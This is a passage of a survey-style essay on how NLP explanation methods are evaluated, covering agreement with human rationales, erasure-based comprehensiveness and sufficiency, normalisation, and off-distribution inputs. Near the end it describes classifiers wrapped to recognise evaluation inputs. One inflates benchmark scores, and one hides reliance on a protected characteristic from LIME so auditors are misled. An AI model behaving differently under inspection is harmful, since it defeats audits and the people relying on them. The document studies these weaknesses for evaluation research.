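A method that always marks what people would mark is easy to build. In *UNIREX*, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) trained one as part of a comparison of ways to produce highlights. A network separate from the classifier learns from human rationales which words people tend to mark, and its training does not depend on how the classifier works.

On Movie Reviews, this explainer had a token F1 of 0.895, against 0.364 for integrated gradients. But removing the words it marked lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 0.024, compared with 0.134 for the words that integrated gradients marked. The two measures rank the methods in opposite order here, although removal tests have problems of their own.

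The pattern varies by dataset. On e-SNLI, removing the words chosen by either method had about the same effect (0.311 and 0.308), as one would expect if that classifier relied on roughly the words that people mark. On short sentences from film reviews, removing the human-trained explainer's words had a slightly larger effect than removing those chosen by integrated gradients (0.142 against 0.119). But that version of integrated gradients took only three steps from the blank input to the real one. With 50 steps, which give a better approximation, the effect more than doubled to 0.265, while agreement with the human annotations, measured by token F1, rose only from 0.508 to 0.527.

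The clearest example comes from CoS-E, where Chan and colleagues report identical agreement scores (a token F1 of 0.698 and an AUPRC of 0.761) for explainers attached to two different classifiers. One classifier received the whole question and was right 64% of the time. The other received only the words its explainer had selected and was right 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among five options. The agreement scores did not depend on how either classifier made its predictions.

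Agreement with human rationales can be a poor measure even of plausibility. Annotators mark evidence for the correct label, so their marks make no sense as an explanation when the model predicts a different label. Chan and colleagues showed five people 50 film-review sentences with highlights and asked them to guess which label the model had predicted. One model was a two-part system whose selector had learned from human rationales. Its highlights matched human rationales with a token F1 of 0.71, among the highest in the comparison, but people guessed its predictions correctly only 41% of the time. They were still more confident in those guesses than in the ones they made from any other machine-made highlights. For "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description", this model marked "bad" and "ridiculous" and predicted "positive". All five people gave that explanation the lowest possible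 rating.

### Training the classifier to look right

Another approach is to train the classifier itself so that its explanations match human rationales. The hope is that it will then rely on the words that people mark. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether it does. The training minimises

classification loss + λ × explanation loss,

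where the explanation loss measures how far the scores from one chosen attribution method are from the human rationale, and λ sets how much that counts. Ferreira and colleagues then applied several other attribution methods, which had played no part in the training. If the classifier had really come to rely on different words, those methods should have shown it too.

When the penalty used the attention weights in the network's top layer, their agreement with the human rationales rose from 35.6 to 78.6 on a scale of 100. Most of the other methods showed little change. ALTI rose from 59.0 to 64.5, and the other four moved by 0.3 points or less. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the network changed its top layer to satisfy the penalty but kept using other words in the layers below, which a researcher who looked only at the top layer's attention weights would have missed.

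Training can force a real change in the model. Ferreira and colleagues required the explanation loss to stay low and used attribution methods that account for every layer, which are harder to satisfy superficially. With one of these methods, ALTI's agreement with the human evidence rose to 87.9, although ALTI was not used in training. But the classifier's F1 score on new sentences of the same kind fell from 94.4 to 91.1, and with another method its score on full-length film reviews fell from 91.0 to 75.8.

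This drop in accuracy also counts against the second premise. If the most accurate classifier relied on the words people mark, pushing a classifier towards those words should not make it worse. The drop could partly reflect poor training methods or incomplete rationales, and Ferreira and colleagues call for better designs. Even so, the ordinary classifier seems to have got some of its accuracy from words that people left unmarked.

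### What agreement can still tell us

Gradients and word deletion do not use human rationales, so their agreement with people cannot result from imitation. Ju and colleagues accept this as a partial defence of the practice they criticise. If a method works only from the model and still picks out the words that people marked, the model is a plausible source of the agreement.

How much the match is worth depends on how sensitive the method is to the model. Suppose it is equally likely, before anyone sees an explanation, that the film-review classifier relied on the adjectives or on the rating. An attribution method marks the adjectives 80% of the time when the classifier relied on them and 20% of the time when it relied on the rating. If the method marks the adjectives, the probability that the classifier relied on them rises from 50% to

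(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 80%.

An explainer trained on human rationales might mark the adjectives 95% of the time in both cases. Its marks would then leave the probability at 50%, even though its agreement score would be higher.

When the attribution method marks "7/10", the probability that the classifier relied on the rating rises to 80% by the same calculation. The mismatch with the human rationales is therefore a reason to suspect the classifier, but an agreement score counts it as a failure of the method.

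The figures of 80% and 20% are invented, and nobody knows the corresponding figures for a real method in advance. A method might favour long or unusual words whatever the model does, and people often mark such words too. A useful check would be to apply the method to an untrained copy of the network. If it agrees with people just as well there, the match comes from the text and the method, and is not evidence of what the model learned.

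Human rationales also have uses that don't depend on the argument, most obviously measuring plausibility. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) includes agreement with human rationales among its measures, on the assumption that users will find explanations that agree with them easier to understand. Plausible explanations can be valuable in themselves, and *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* says a fluent rationale may be enough for tasks such as suggesting a possible reason, helping annotators and generating hypotheses. Because of the problem Chan and colleagues found, though, it makes sense to compare explanations with human rationales only where the model's output matches the label the annotators were justifying.

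A second use of human rationales is in training. In the 2007 film-review study, highlighted phrases made a classifier more accurate. Resck and colleagues also use rationales to change the classifier, but keep the explanation method out of the training. They train the classifier to give the correct label a high score when it sees only the words that people marked, and a lower score when it sees random words from the same text. For a hate-speech classifier based on a small language model, this raised AUPRC by 1.1 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies gained 7.0 points of AUPRC but lost 9.4 points of accuracy.

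Jacovi and Goldberg objected to plausibility as a goal because it encourages persuasive explanations. Resck and colleagues reply that their explainer isn't trained to persuade, since only the model's decisions change. This is a good answer, and it avoids the problem Ferreira and colleagues found, in which the network satisfies the penalty on one attribution method without changing much else. Faithfulness still needs to be tested, because Resck and colleagues measured the gain in plausibility mainly with LIME, and they assume that LIME's explanations reflect the change in the classifier.

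The third use is to check whether a model is right for the right reasons. In *BAGEL*, a benchmark for explanations of neural networks that process graphs, Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) group faithfulness with the measures that evaluate the explanation method, and agreement with human rationales with those that evaluate the model. They object to calling this agreement "accuracy", because an explanation that resembles a person's reasons may not contain the model's.

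On this reading, the average of 0.6 in the film-review example shows that the classifier relied on something other than the adjectives in 40 of the 100 reviews, and it does not count against the faithful method. But the average would also be 0.6 if the classifier used the adjectives every time and the attribution method missed them in 40 reviews. Telling these two cases apart requires a test of the method that does not use human rationales.

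## Testing an explanation by erasing words

Anyone who suspects that the film-review classifier relies on "7/10" can delete the rating and see what happens to the confidence. DeYoung and colleagues turned this idea into two scores, which both track the model's confidence in the label it gave to the full text:

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the marked words

sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence on the marked words alone

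A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model loses confidence without the marked words. A low sufficiency score is good because it means the marked words alone keep the model confident. Either score can be negative, since deleting words sometimes makes a model more confident.

Suppose the classifier relies mostly on ratings. Its confidence in "positive" is 0.94 on the full review, and the two explanations score as follows.

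| | Explanation A ("wonderful, moving") | Explanation B ("7/10") |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.94 − 0.91 = 0.03 | 0.94 − 0.58 = 0.36 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.94 − 0.66 = 0.28 | 0.94 − 0.92 = 0.02 |

Explanation B, which scored 0 for agreement with the human rationale, now does better on both measures.

An explanation that marked the whole review would score even better. If the classifier's confidence on an empty text is 0.50, marking everything gives a comprehensiveness of 0.44 and a perfect sufficiency of 0, but the reader learns nothing from it. Comparisons are therefore fair only between explanations of similar length. For attribution methods, DeYoung and colleagues erase (or keep) the top-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens and average the results. They also score a random ranking for reference.

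The erasure scores and the agreement scores often ranked the methods differently. In all seven ERASER datasets, LIME scored better than attention weights on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but attention matched the human rationales better in five of them. On CoS-E, LIME matched the human rationales less well than a random ranking did, but its comprehensiveness was 0.223, compared with 0.080 for attention and 0.072 for the random ranking.

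### Human rationales under the same test

Carton and colleagues applied erasure to the human rationales themselves. They used four datasets from ERASER (Movie Reviews, FEVER, MultiRC and e-SNLI), the Wikipedia comments with and without personal attacks, and SST, a collection of short film-review snippets. SST had no highlighted evidence, but it had human sentiment ratings for every phrase, so an algorithm selected as rationales the phrases with stronger sentiment than any of their parts.

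Carton and colleagues trained four kinds of model on each dataset. Logistic regression adds up a weight for each word, and a random forest takes a vote among many decision trees. The other two were neural networks. An LSTM reads a text word by word, and RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, was generally the most accurate of the four. Carton and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so the figures below are converted. They also count any rise in confidence after erasure as no change.

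Given only the words in human rationales, RoBERTa, the best model, had worse sufficiency than logistic regression or the random forest on five of the six datasets. It should have done well if those words contain what a good model needs. Its comprehensiveness was 0.3 to 0.5, far higher than that of the two simple models. RoBERTa's second-highest comprehensiveness was on Movie Reviews, whose annotators had not tried to mark everything.

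Some of the poor scores came from relevant words that the annotators had left unmarked. In the example with the unmarked album title, the model's confidence fell by 0.995 when it was given only the marked words. In the example with the overlooked second attack, deleting the marked attack lowered the model's confidence by only 0.001.

Other poor scores are harder to blame on the annotators. In one e-SNLI pair, the first sentence says that a man "sits" on a couch and the second says that he is "laying down" on it. The human rationale is "sits" and "laying". Deleting those two words lowered the model's confidence in a contradiction by 0.999, but keeping only those two lowered it by 0.998, even though a person can see the conflict from them alone. Carton and colleagues attribute the failure to the model, which had not learned the rule that people expected. A two-word input is also unlike the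 model's training data, a problem that *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance* (2021) examines.

The strangest result came from comments without an attack, where the formula could give almost perfect sufficiency to an explanation that marked nothing. The human rationale for "makes sense . have a good one ." is empty. RoBERTa predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, so erasing the whole comment lowered its confidence by only 0.029.

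### Correcting for the empty text

Carton and colleagues' remedy is to compare each score with the most that erasure could be expected to change. They define the null difference as the confidence on the full text minus the confidence on an empty one, and scale both scores by it. With sufficiency in its usual direction, this amounts to two divisions:

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

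normalised sufficiency = sufficiency / null difference

They limit results to the range 0 to 1. In the film review, the null difference is 0.94 − 0.50 = 0.44. Explanation A gets a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.03 / 0.44 = 0.07 and a normalised sufficiency of 0.28 / 0.44 = 0.64. Explanation B gets 0.82 and 0.05. Dividing both explanations' scores by the same number cannot change their order, but it makes the scores easier to read. B's comprehensiveness of 0.82 means that deleting "7/10" removes about four fifths of the confidence that the whole text provides.

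The correction matters more when comparing different texts. For the harmless Wikipedia comment, the null difference and the sufficiency are both 0.029, so normalised sufficiency is 1, the worst possible. Across the dataset, the marks on harmless comments were barely more informative than no marks. Normalisation also removed a gap in FEVER, where erasing the evidence had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones. A similar gap between labels remained in Movie Reviews and MultiRC, so the models' default answers cannot explain it.

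Normalisation also helps to explain why the weaker models had looked better on sufficiency. Logistic regression was often only 50% to 70% confident on SST. A model that is 60% confident on the full text and 50% confident on an empty one can lose only 0.1, so even useless marks get a sufficiency of about 0.1. A model that starts at 99% can lose much more. After normalisation the weaker models no longer had a general advantage, but logistic regression now scored very well on SST in both measures, because its null differences were small and dividing by a small number makes modest effects look large.

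Two further results are reasons not to read much into small differences in erasure scores. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but its erasure scores sometimes kept fluctuating, so two versions of the same model can be equally accurate and still score differently. Lower confidence also doesn't always mean a wrong answer. On MultiRC, RoBERTa's confidence fell by 0.15 on average when it was given only the marked sentences, yet it answered more questions correctly than with the full passage.

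### What happens as marks are dropped

A single pair of scores cannot show whether a rationale is concise or padded with useless words. Carton and colleagues therefore drop marks at random, from none to all in steps of 5%, and recompute both normalised scores at each step, averaging over several random draws. They call the results fidelity curves.

Dropping the mark on a word removes that word from the text that the sufficiency test keeps and returns it to the text that the comprehensiveness test leaves behind. Suppose a model needs only one of "great", "superb" and "beautiful" to predict "positive". With one mark dropped, the other two words are still enough, so sufficiency barely worsens. But the dropped word restores the model's confidence in the comprehensiveness test, so comprehensiveness falls sharply. If the model instead needs both "sits" and "laying", either word alone is useless,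 so dropping one mark makes sufficiency much worse and barely changes comprehensiveness. The table gives the four patterns.

| Human rationale | Marked words stop being enough | Comprehensiveness falls |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | Quickly | Quickly |
| Redundant | Slowly | Quickly |
| Padded with irrelevant words | Slowly | Slowly |
| Made of words that work only together | Quickly | Slowly |

For RoBERTa, the rationales in Movie Reviews, SST and the Wikipedia comments showed the redundant pattern, which makes sense for texts that express the same opinion several times. Those in e-SNLI and MultiRC mostly showed dependence. MultiRC's questions were designed to require information from several sentences. On FEVER, both scores worsened quickly. According to Carton and colleagues' key, this means that the rationales were concise, but in the text they interpret it as a sign of irrelevant words.

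### Comparing one model with another

The null difference corrects for a model's default answer but not for how the model combines words. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two models simple enough that the right explanation is known. Each model adds up the weights of four features, all present, to reach an output of 1, so ranking the features by weight explains it perfectly. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in one model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the other.

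To score a ranking, they delete the features one at a time, most important first, and average the total drop in output after each deletion. For the model with evenly spread weights, the drops are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, which average 0.75. For the model that depends mainly on one feature, they are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, which average 0.90. Two perfect explanations get different scores because one model spreads its reliance more widely. Dividing by the null difference would not change either score, since it is 1 for both models.

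Interactions between features can have a larger effect. Edin and colleagues built one model in which either of two features is enough and another that needs both. They tried every possible order of deletion and found that scores ranged from 0.325 to 0.6 for the first model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the second, so even the worst order for the second model scores higher than the best order for the first.

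They propose to normalise by these limits:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible).

Both perfect rankings of the additive models then score 1. Real texts have far too many orders to try, so an approximate search keeps only the most promising partial orders at each step.

The limits vary widely. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a raw score of 0.25 would be good for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared raw scores across models, including the one by Resck and colleagues, and suspect that these studies' conclusions may be wrong.

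Normalising often reordered the models but mostly preserved the order of attribution methods within each model. Agreement between raw and normalised rankings, where 1 means identical, ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 for methods and from 0.25 to 1 for models, depending on the dataset and score. Edin and colleagues therefore consider normalisation unnecessary when the only goal is to rank methods on a single model. Skipping it saves time, because the search took about ten minutes for a 512-token text, and one news dataset needed a search 200 times as wide.

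### Is erasure just another attribution method?

A normalised score shows how close a ranking comes to the best one that erasure could find. Ju and colleagues object to using erasure as the standard. Deleting one word and measuring the drop in confidence is itself an attribution method, called leave-one-out. They argue that an erasure score measures how similar two attribution methods are, and that nobody has shown that the one used as the standard is faithful.

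If they are right, which method scores best should depend on how the test removes words. They checked this on a BERT classifier of film-review sentences with three attribution methods. Leave-one-out deletes a word. Marg replaces it with other words that a language model considers likely in that position. HEDGE scores a stretch of text by covering all the other words with a meaningless padding token. The table gives the scores under three versions of the test, where higher is better.

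| Method | Delete the important words | Replace the important words | Pad the unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method came first in the test that most resembled it. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to rank attribution methods, because anyone can choose the version of the test that favours their own method. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) likewise argues that rankings based on deleting or inserting features depend heavily on what replaces a missing feature.

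The table supports a narrower conclusion than the one Ju and colleagues draw. The test that HEDGE won not only removes words differently from the other two but also alters the unimportant words instead of the important ones, which makes it closer to sufficiency than to comprehensiveness. HEDGE came last in every test that altered the important words, including two that used a different summary score. Changing only how the important words were removed reversed the ranking of leave-one-out and Marg. Marg's lead in the table is only 0.013, but this reversal is still enough to undermine a claim that either method is more faithful than the other.

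In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) accept the circularity and use the metrics themselves to find explanations. Leave-one-out provably gets the best possible result on two published tests, one of which checks whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the label. They ask why anyone would use another method if such a test measures the quality of an explanation. For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they search directly for the ranking with the best scores. On a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, their search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020, against 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME, the best of the established methods, and took slightly less time.

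An explanation built to pass a test might do so only because of quirks in the test. Zhou and Shah found little sign of this. When they deleted words in the order their search ranked them, the label changed after 25% of the words on average, compared with 28% for LIME and 41% for leave-one-out, although the search did not optimize that measure. Its scores were still the best after they moderately shuffled the ranking. The search also found single words that they had planted in the training data as the only clue to the label, but it missed many planted clues of other kinds.

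Their figures also weaken the objection. Resembling the test helps a method but doesn't guarantee it the best score. Leave-one-out deletes words, as their comprehensiveness test does, but it scored only 0.509, behind LIME and also behind integrated gradients (0.525), which deletes nothing. A test that removes many words together picks up combinations that deleting one word at a time misses.

Defenders of erasure can also reply that it checks a definite claim. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight tests of faithfulness in a common form that specifies which altered inputs to try, which model response would support the explanation, and how to combine the results. Some of the eight check the same claims as comprehensiveness or sufficiency, and others check whether the importance scores predict how much each alteration changes the model's response. If an explanation means "the confidence would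 fall without these words", deleting the words is the direct way to check it. Leave-one-out does well under deletion because it makes nearly the same claim. On this view, a test can show that a method is right about the effects of deletion, but researchers go wrong when they call the winner the most faithful method without saying what it is faithful about.

This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but "without these words" is still ambiguous.

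Explanation B has a comprehensiveness of 0.36 under deletion, but it could score close to 0 in a test that replaces words, as Marg does. A language model filling the gap after "a wonderful, moving finish" would mostly suggest other high ratings, such as "8/10", so the classifier's confidence would barely change. The scores would differ because deletion leaves the classifier with no rating, while replacement gives it a different but likely one. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether a choice like this is part of the claim or a source of measurement error, and think the answer depends on the setting.

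### Testing the tests

Researchers have tried to find out which of several erasure scores can identify a faithful explanation. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) begins with an example where the scores conflict. For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", sufficiency ranked leave-one-out first of four explanation methods and LIME last. A score based on how many words must be removed before the label changes reversed those two positions.

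They define a score's diagnosticity as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

diagnosticity = P(the score prefers u to v, given that u is more faithful than v).

Estimating diagnosticity requires pairs of explanations in which the more faithful one is already known. Chan, Kong and Liang paired the output of an established attribution method with random importance scores, assuming that the method's output was very likely to be more faithful. They prove that if the chance of the random scores being more faithful is below a small ε, the resulting error in diagnosticity is also below ε. Of the six scores they compared, sufficiency and comprehensiveness had the highest diagnosticity and required the least computation. Scores based on whether the label changes had the lowest diagnosticity.

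Distinguishing an attribution method from random numbers is an easy test, and a score that passes it may not be good enough for choosing between two serious methods. The test is also still somewhat circular, because some of the "faithful" explanations came from LIME and leave-one-out, which both work by deleting words.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tests scores that measure the faithfulness of explanations written in sentences. Several of these scores work by erasure. One cuts the model's written reasoning short, and another replaces it with dots. To test the scores, the paper obtains pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations by changing what the model believes. Suppose one copy of a language model has been told that Berlin is the capital of France, and another copy that London is. Asked whether Paris is the capital, both should answer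 "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, and a good score should distinguish the two cases.

None of the seven kinds of score beat guessing, which would be right half the time, on all four tasks with both small language models. On fact-checking questions, replacing the reasoning with dots identified the faithful explanation 82% of the time for one model but only 28% for the other. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, no score was significantly better than chance. Results did not consistently improve with size in tests on models of up to 72 billion parameters.

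Scores that recorded only whether the answer changed did far worse than those that measured the change in confidence. On the fact-checking questions, the yes-or-no version of the dots test was right 0.8% of the time. Much of this is because ties count as failures, and a yes-or-no score often gives both explanations the same result. Those ties are still a practical reason to measure confidence, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do.

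These results depend on the edits having worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring how often the explanation that matched an edited model's new belief was less surprising to the model than the rival explanation. It nearly always was on the fact-checking questions, but the rate fell below 50% on a task about analogies between countries and their capitals. The highest diagnosticity in the study, 0.939, comes from that analogy task, where the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" are least secure. Zaman and Srivastava also suspect that some of the disagreement between the two models arises because models rarely encounter reasoning cut off mid-sentence, so a model's confidence may fall because the text is odd, even if the missing part didn't matter.

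## Why inputs with words removed can mislead

Deleting "7/10" from the film review lowers the classifier's confidence from 0.94 to 0.58. The confidence may have fallen because the classifier lost its main evidence, or simply because the text is unfamiliar. If every review in the training data ended in a rating, a review without one is off-distribution, meaning that it differs in kind from the inputs the model was trained on.

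Sufficiency tests produce inputs even less like real text, such as "wonderful, moving" on its own. If an explanation marks 1% of an average text in Movie Reviews, the test keeps only about eight of the 774 tokens.

Researchers have raised two separate objections to testing a model on inputs with words removed. The first is that when the model's confidence falls, the test cannot show whether it fell because the model relied on the missing words or because the altered text is unlike its training data. The second is that a model's output on unfamiliar text depends on chance details of its training, which importance scores are not meant to measure.

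### Lost evidence or a strange input

Machine learning assumes that a model will meet the same kind of data in use as in training, and erasing parts of an input breaks this assumption. In an early paper on this confound, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argue that without retraining the model, nobody can tell whether its performance fell because the erased parts were informative or because the input no longer resembled the training data. When they blanked out a random 90% of each image, an image classifier's accuracy fell from about 77% to 0.5%, but a classifier retrained on such images still reached about 64%.

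They also illustrate the risk with invented data. Each example has 16 numbers, only four of which carry information about the label. After training a linear classifier on this data, they removed the numbers in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Accuracy soon fell, so an erasure test would give a good score to a ranking that is exactly backwards.

The ranking is backwards as a description of the data, but the erasure test correctly showed that this classifier depended on the twelve uninformative numbers. In the formula that generates the data, a single random disturbance affects all 16 numbers. The twelve carry no information about the label, but a linear classifier can use them to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the four informative ones, so the fitting procedure gives them weight. When they are removed, the subtraction fails and accuracy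 drops.

Hase, Xie and Bansal make the general version of this reply in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance* (2021). For a single trained model, they write, "there is no ambiguity about what causes a drop in model confidence", because replacing the words changed the output. The model might have answered differently if it had been trained on such inputs, but it would then be a different model.

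The reply is correct if explanation B claims only that the classifier's confidence would fall without the rating. But many readers will take the explanation to mean that the classifier treated "7/10" as evidence that the review was positive. The confound remains for this stronger claim, because the size of the fall does not reveal its cause. Confidence would also fall in a classifier that became unsure of any review without a rating.

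### What the data never taught the model

Hase and colleagues still object to off-distribution inputs, for a different reason. They borrow Jacovi and Goldberg's idea that an explanation can mislead by conveying something other than what readers assume. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People expect an importance score to reflect how the model has learned to treat parts of the input as evidence.
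2. On inputs unlike its training data, a model's output depends heavily on its initial weights, the random seed used in training, and its designers' choices, because it had no data to learn from there.
3. Erasure scores, and attribution methods that work by erasure, use the model's output on such inputs.
4. So these scores partly reflect things that people do not expect them to reflect.

In a thought experiment, someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary. To measure a word's importance, they replace it with the mask token, a special placeholder. Each text is one word long, so every test compares the model's output on that word with its output on a lone mask token. The dictionary contains no mask tokens, so the sentiment training never taught the model how to classify one.

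Suppose that two copies of this classifier differ only in their random seed. Both are 95% confident that "wonderful" is positive and that "dreadful" is negative. Given the mask token, the first copy assigns "positive" a probability of 0.50 and the second assigns it 0.90. The importance scores are then:

| Word | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| "wonderful" | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |
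| "dreadful" | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 |

The copies treat both words identically, but the second copy seems to rely on "dreadful" and hardly at all on "wonderful". This difference comes entirely from the mask token.

Carton and colleagues' normalisation would fix this case. If the lone mask token counts as the empty text, every score equals its own null difference, so each word gets a normalised score of 1, which is correct because the classifier had nothing else to use. In longer texts, however, erasure leaves a fragment, and the model's response to an empty text may not predict its response to a fragment well.

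The first premise relies on the usual description of importance scores, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that different groups of people will read the scores differently. An engineer who wants to know how a classifier will handle reviews with missing ratings needs to know about its quirks, including those that came from the seed. The seed can also affect what a model learns. If it determined whether the classifier relies on ratings or on adjectives, a faithful explanation has to reflect that. The premise is safest when it excludes only influences that don't affect what the model learns.

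The second premise holds more for some inputs than for others. Models generalise, and a long review with one adjective missing is close to many reviews in the training data. Comprehensiveness should therefore be less affected than sufficiency when an explanation marks only a few words. The mask token also appeared often in BERT's original training on general text, but Hase and colleagues count it as off-distribution because it was absent from the later training on the task.

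An unfamiliar input does not always make a model less confident. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which a classifier of handwritten digits was 91% confident about an image of random noise. Unfamiliarity can therefore make an erasure score too high or too low, so subtracting a fixed amount cannot correct for it.

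The third premise is true by definition, so most of the dispute is about how far a model's behaviour on altered texts departs from what it learned from its training data.

### Five ways to remove a word

If unfamiliarity is a matter of degree, some ways of removing words may do less damage than others. Hase and colleagues compared five.

| Method | What happens to a removed word |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | It keeps its place, but the network gives it no attention weight |
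| Mask token | A placeholder takes its place |
| Deletion | It disappears, and the remaining words close up |
| Zero vector | The list of numbers that represents it becomes all zeros |
| Marginalising | A language model fills the gap in several ways, and the test averages the classifier's outputs |

They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, with different seeds, on each of two datasets: SNLI, the sentence pairs behind e-SNLI, and SST-2, a two-label version of the SST film-review snippets. Then they removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. Every method removed the same tokens, so they attribute any difference in accuracy to how unfamiliar the altered texts were.

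The attention mask and the mask token did best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI, 2.4 for BERT on SST-2, 4.7 for RoBERTa on SST-2 and 5.5 for RoBERTa on SNLI. With BERT on SST-2, the zero vector was up to 10.5 points less accurate than the mask token. Deletion, which ERASER uses, trailed the attention mask by up to 4.7 points with RoBERTa on SST-2. The attention mask may do better than deletion partly because it leaves the remaining words in their original positions.

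Marginalising produces the most natural texts, but surprisingly, its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best method. This is probably because the words that fill the gaps add new evidence. A language model that completes "a slow start but a ___ finish" may supply "dull" as readily as "wonderful", and the classifier will respond to the new word. If so, accuracy is a poor measure of how unfamiliar this method's texts are to the classifier.

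The experiment also leaves part of the second premise untested. Low accuracy shows that a model performs poorly on altered texts, but not that its seed or initial weights determine its predictions on them. A more direct test would give the ten copies the same altered text and check whether their predictions differ more than they do on the original.

Two older papers show why every method of replacement is open to criticism. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) uses ideas from causal inference to distinguish changing one part of an input from observing it, and calls it conceptually wrong to average over replacements chosen to fit the rest of the input. In the film review, such a replacement for "7/10" might be "8/10", which would restore the evidence that was removed. But *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out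 that replacements chosen without regard to fit can create strange text, with combinations that were not in the model's training data.

Hase and colleagues prefer to change how the model is trained. They found that including texts with missing words in the training data made the choice of method matter much less.

### A classifier that recognises the test

Texts with missing words look different from ordinary ones, so a model could detect them and behave differently. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built such a model in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

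Their system wraps an existing classifier in a second model, which they call a case detector. For a task with two labels, the detector sorts inputs into five cases: an ordinary text, the marked words for either label, and the remainder of a text for either label after the marked words have gone. The wrapper then works as follows:

- Given an ordinary text, it passes the text to the original classifier and returns its output.
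- Given only the marked words for a label, it returns a confidence of 1 in that label.
- Given a text without its marked words, it returns a confidence of 0 in the label they were marked for.

Hsia and colleagues trained the detector on the original texts and the fragments that each explanation method produces from them. On Movie Reviews it identified the right case between 85% and 94% of the time, depending on the explanation method. The table gives the scores for highlights covering 10% of each review, with sufficiency converted so that lower is better.

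| Highlights | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The classifier's F1 score on ordinary reviews stayed at 92.4 throughout. Random highlights, which don't depend on what either classifier does, got a far better comprehensiveness score on the wrapped classifier than LIME did on the original.

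Sufficiency barely changed for three of the four methods because it had little room to improve. The original classifier was already 86% confident on average when it saw only the marked words, but it was still 78% confident without them, which left comprehensiveness plenty of room to rise. No wrapper can raise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency above 1, because if the confidence on the full text is c, comprehensiveness cannot exceed c and sufficiency cannot fall below c − 1. With LIME's highlights on BoolQ, the wrapped classifier reached that limit.

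The experiment shows that two classifiers can give the same outputs and the same explanations on every ordinary text and still get very different erasure scores. A high score alone therefore cannot establish that an explanation identifies what the model used on the original text. A system can also rank higher on a benchmark that uses these scores by detecting the test.

The jump from 0.18 to 0.89 does not show that the scores are wrong for ordinary classifiers. Nobody trains an ordinary classifier to recognise fragments, and we cannot infer from the jump how far off the original 0.18 was. Even for the wrapped classifier, the scores are accurate in a narrow sense, because its confidence falls sharply when the marked words are removed.

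Deliberate concealment is a more serious worry than an inflated benchmark. Hsia and colleagues describe an earlier wrapper, by other researchers, that used the same weakness to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive characteristic from LIME. A lender could use such a wrapper to decide real applications by a protected characteristic and LIME's altered copies by something harmless, and an auditor who trusted the resulting scores would find nothing wrong.

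Some evidence that scores can mislead without deliberate manipulation comes from networks that classify graphs such as molecules. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) compared explanations by whether the marked part of a graph alone preserved the network's output. On one dataset, the best score went to an explanation that inverted the supposedly correct one, and on another it went to random marks. They also found that the network's internal representations of fragments of toxic molecules resembled those of harmless molecules. As they acknowledge, the scores alone are not enough to tell whether the fragments misled the network or the network relied on something other than the parts people consider correct.

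### Large language models

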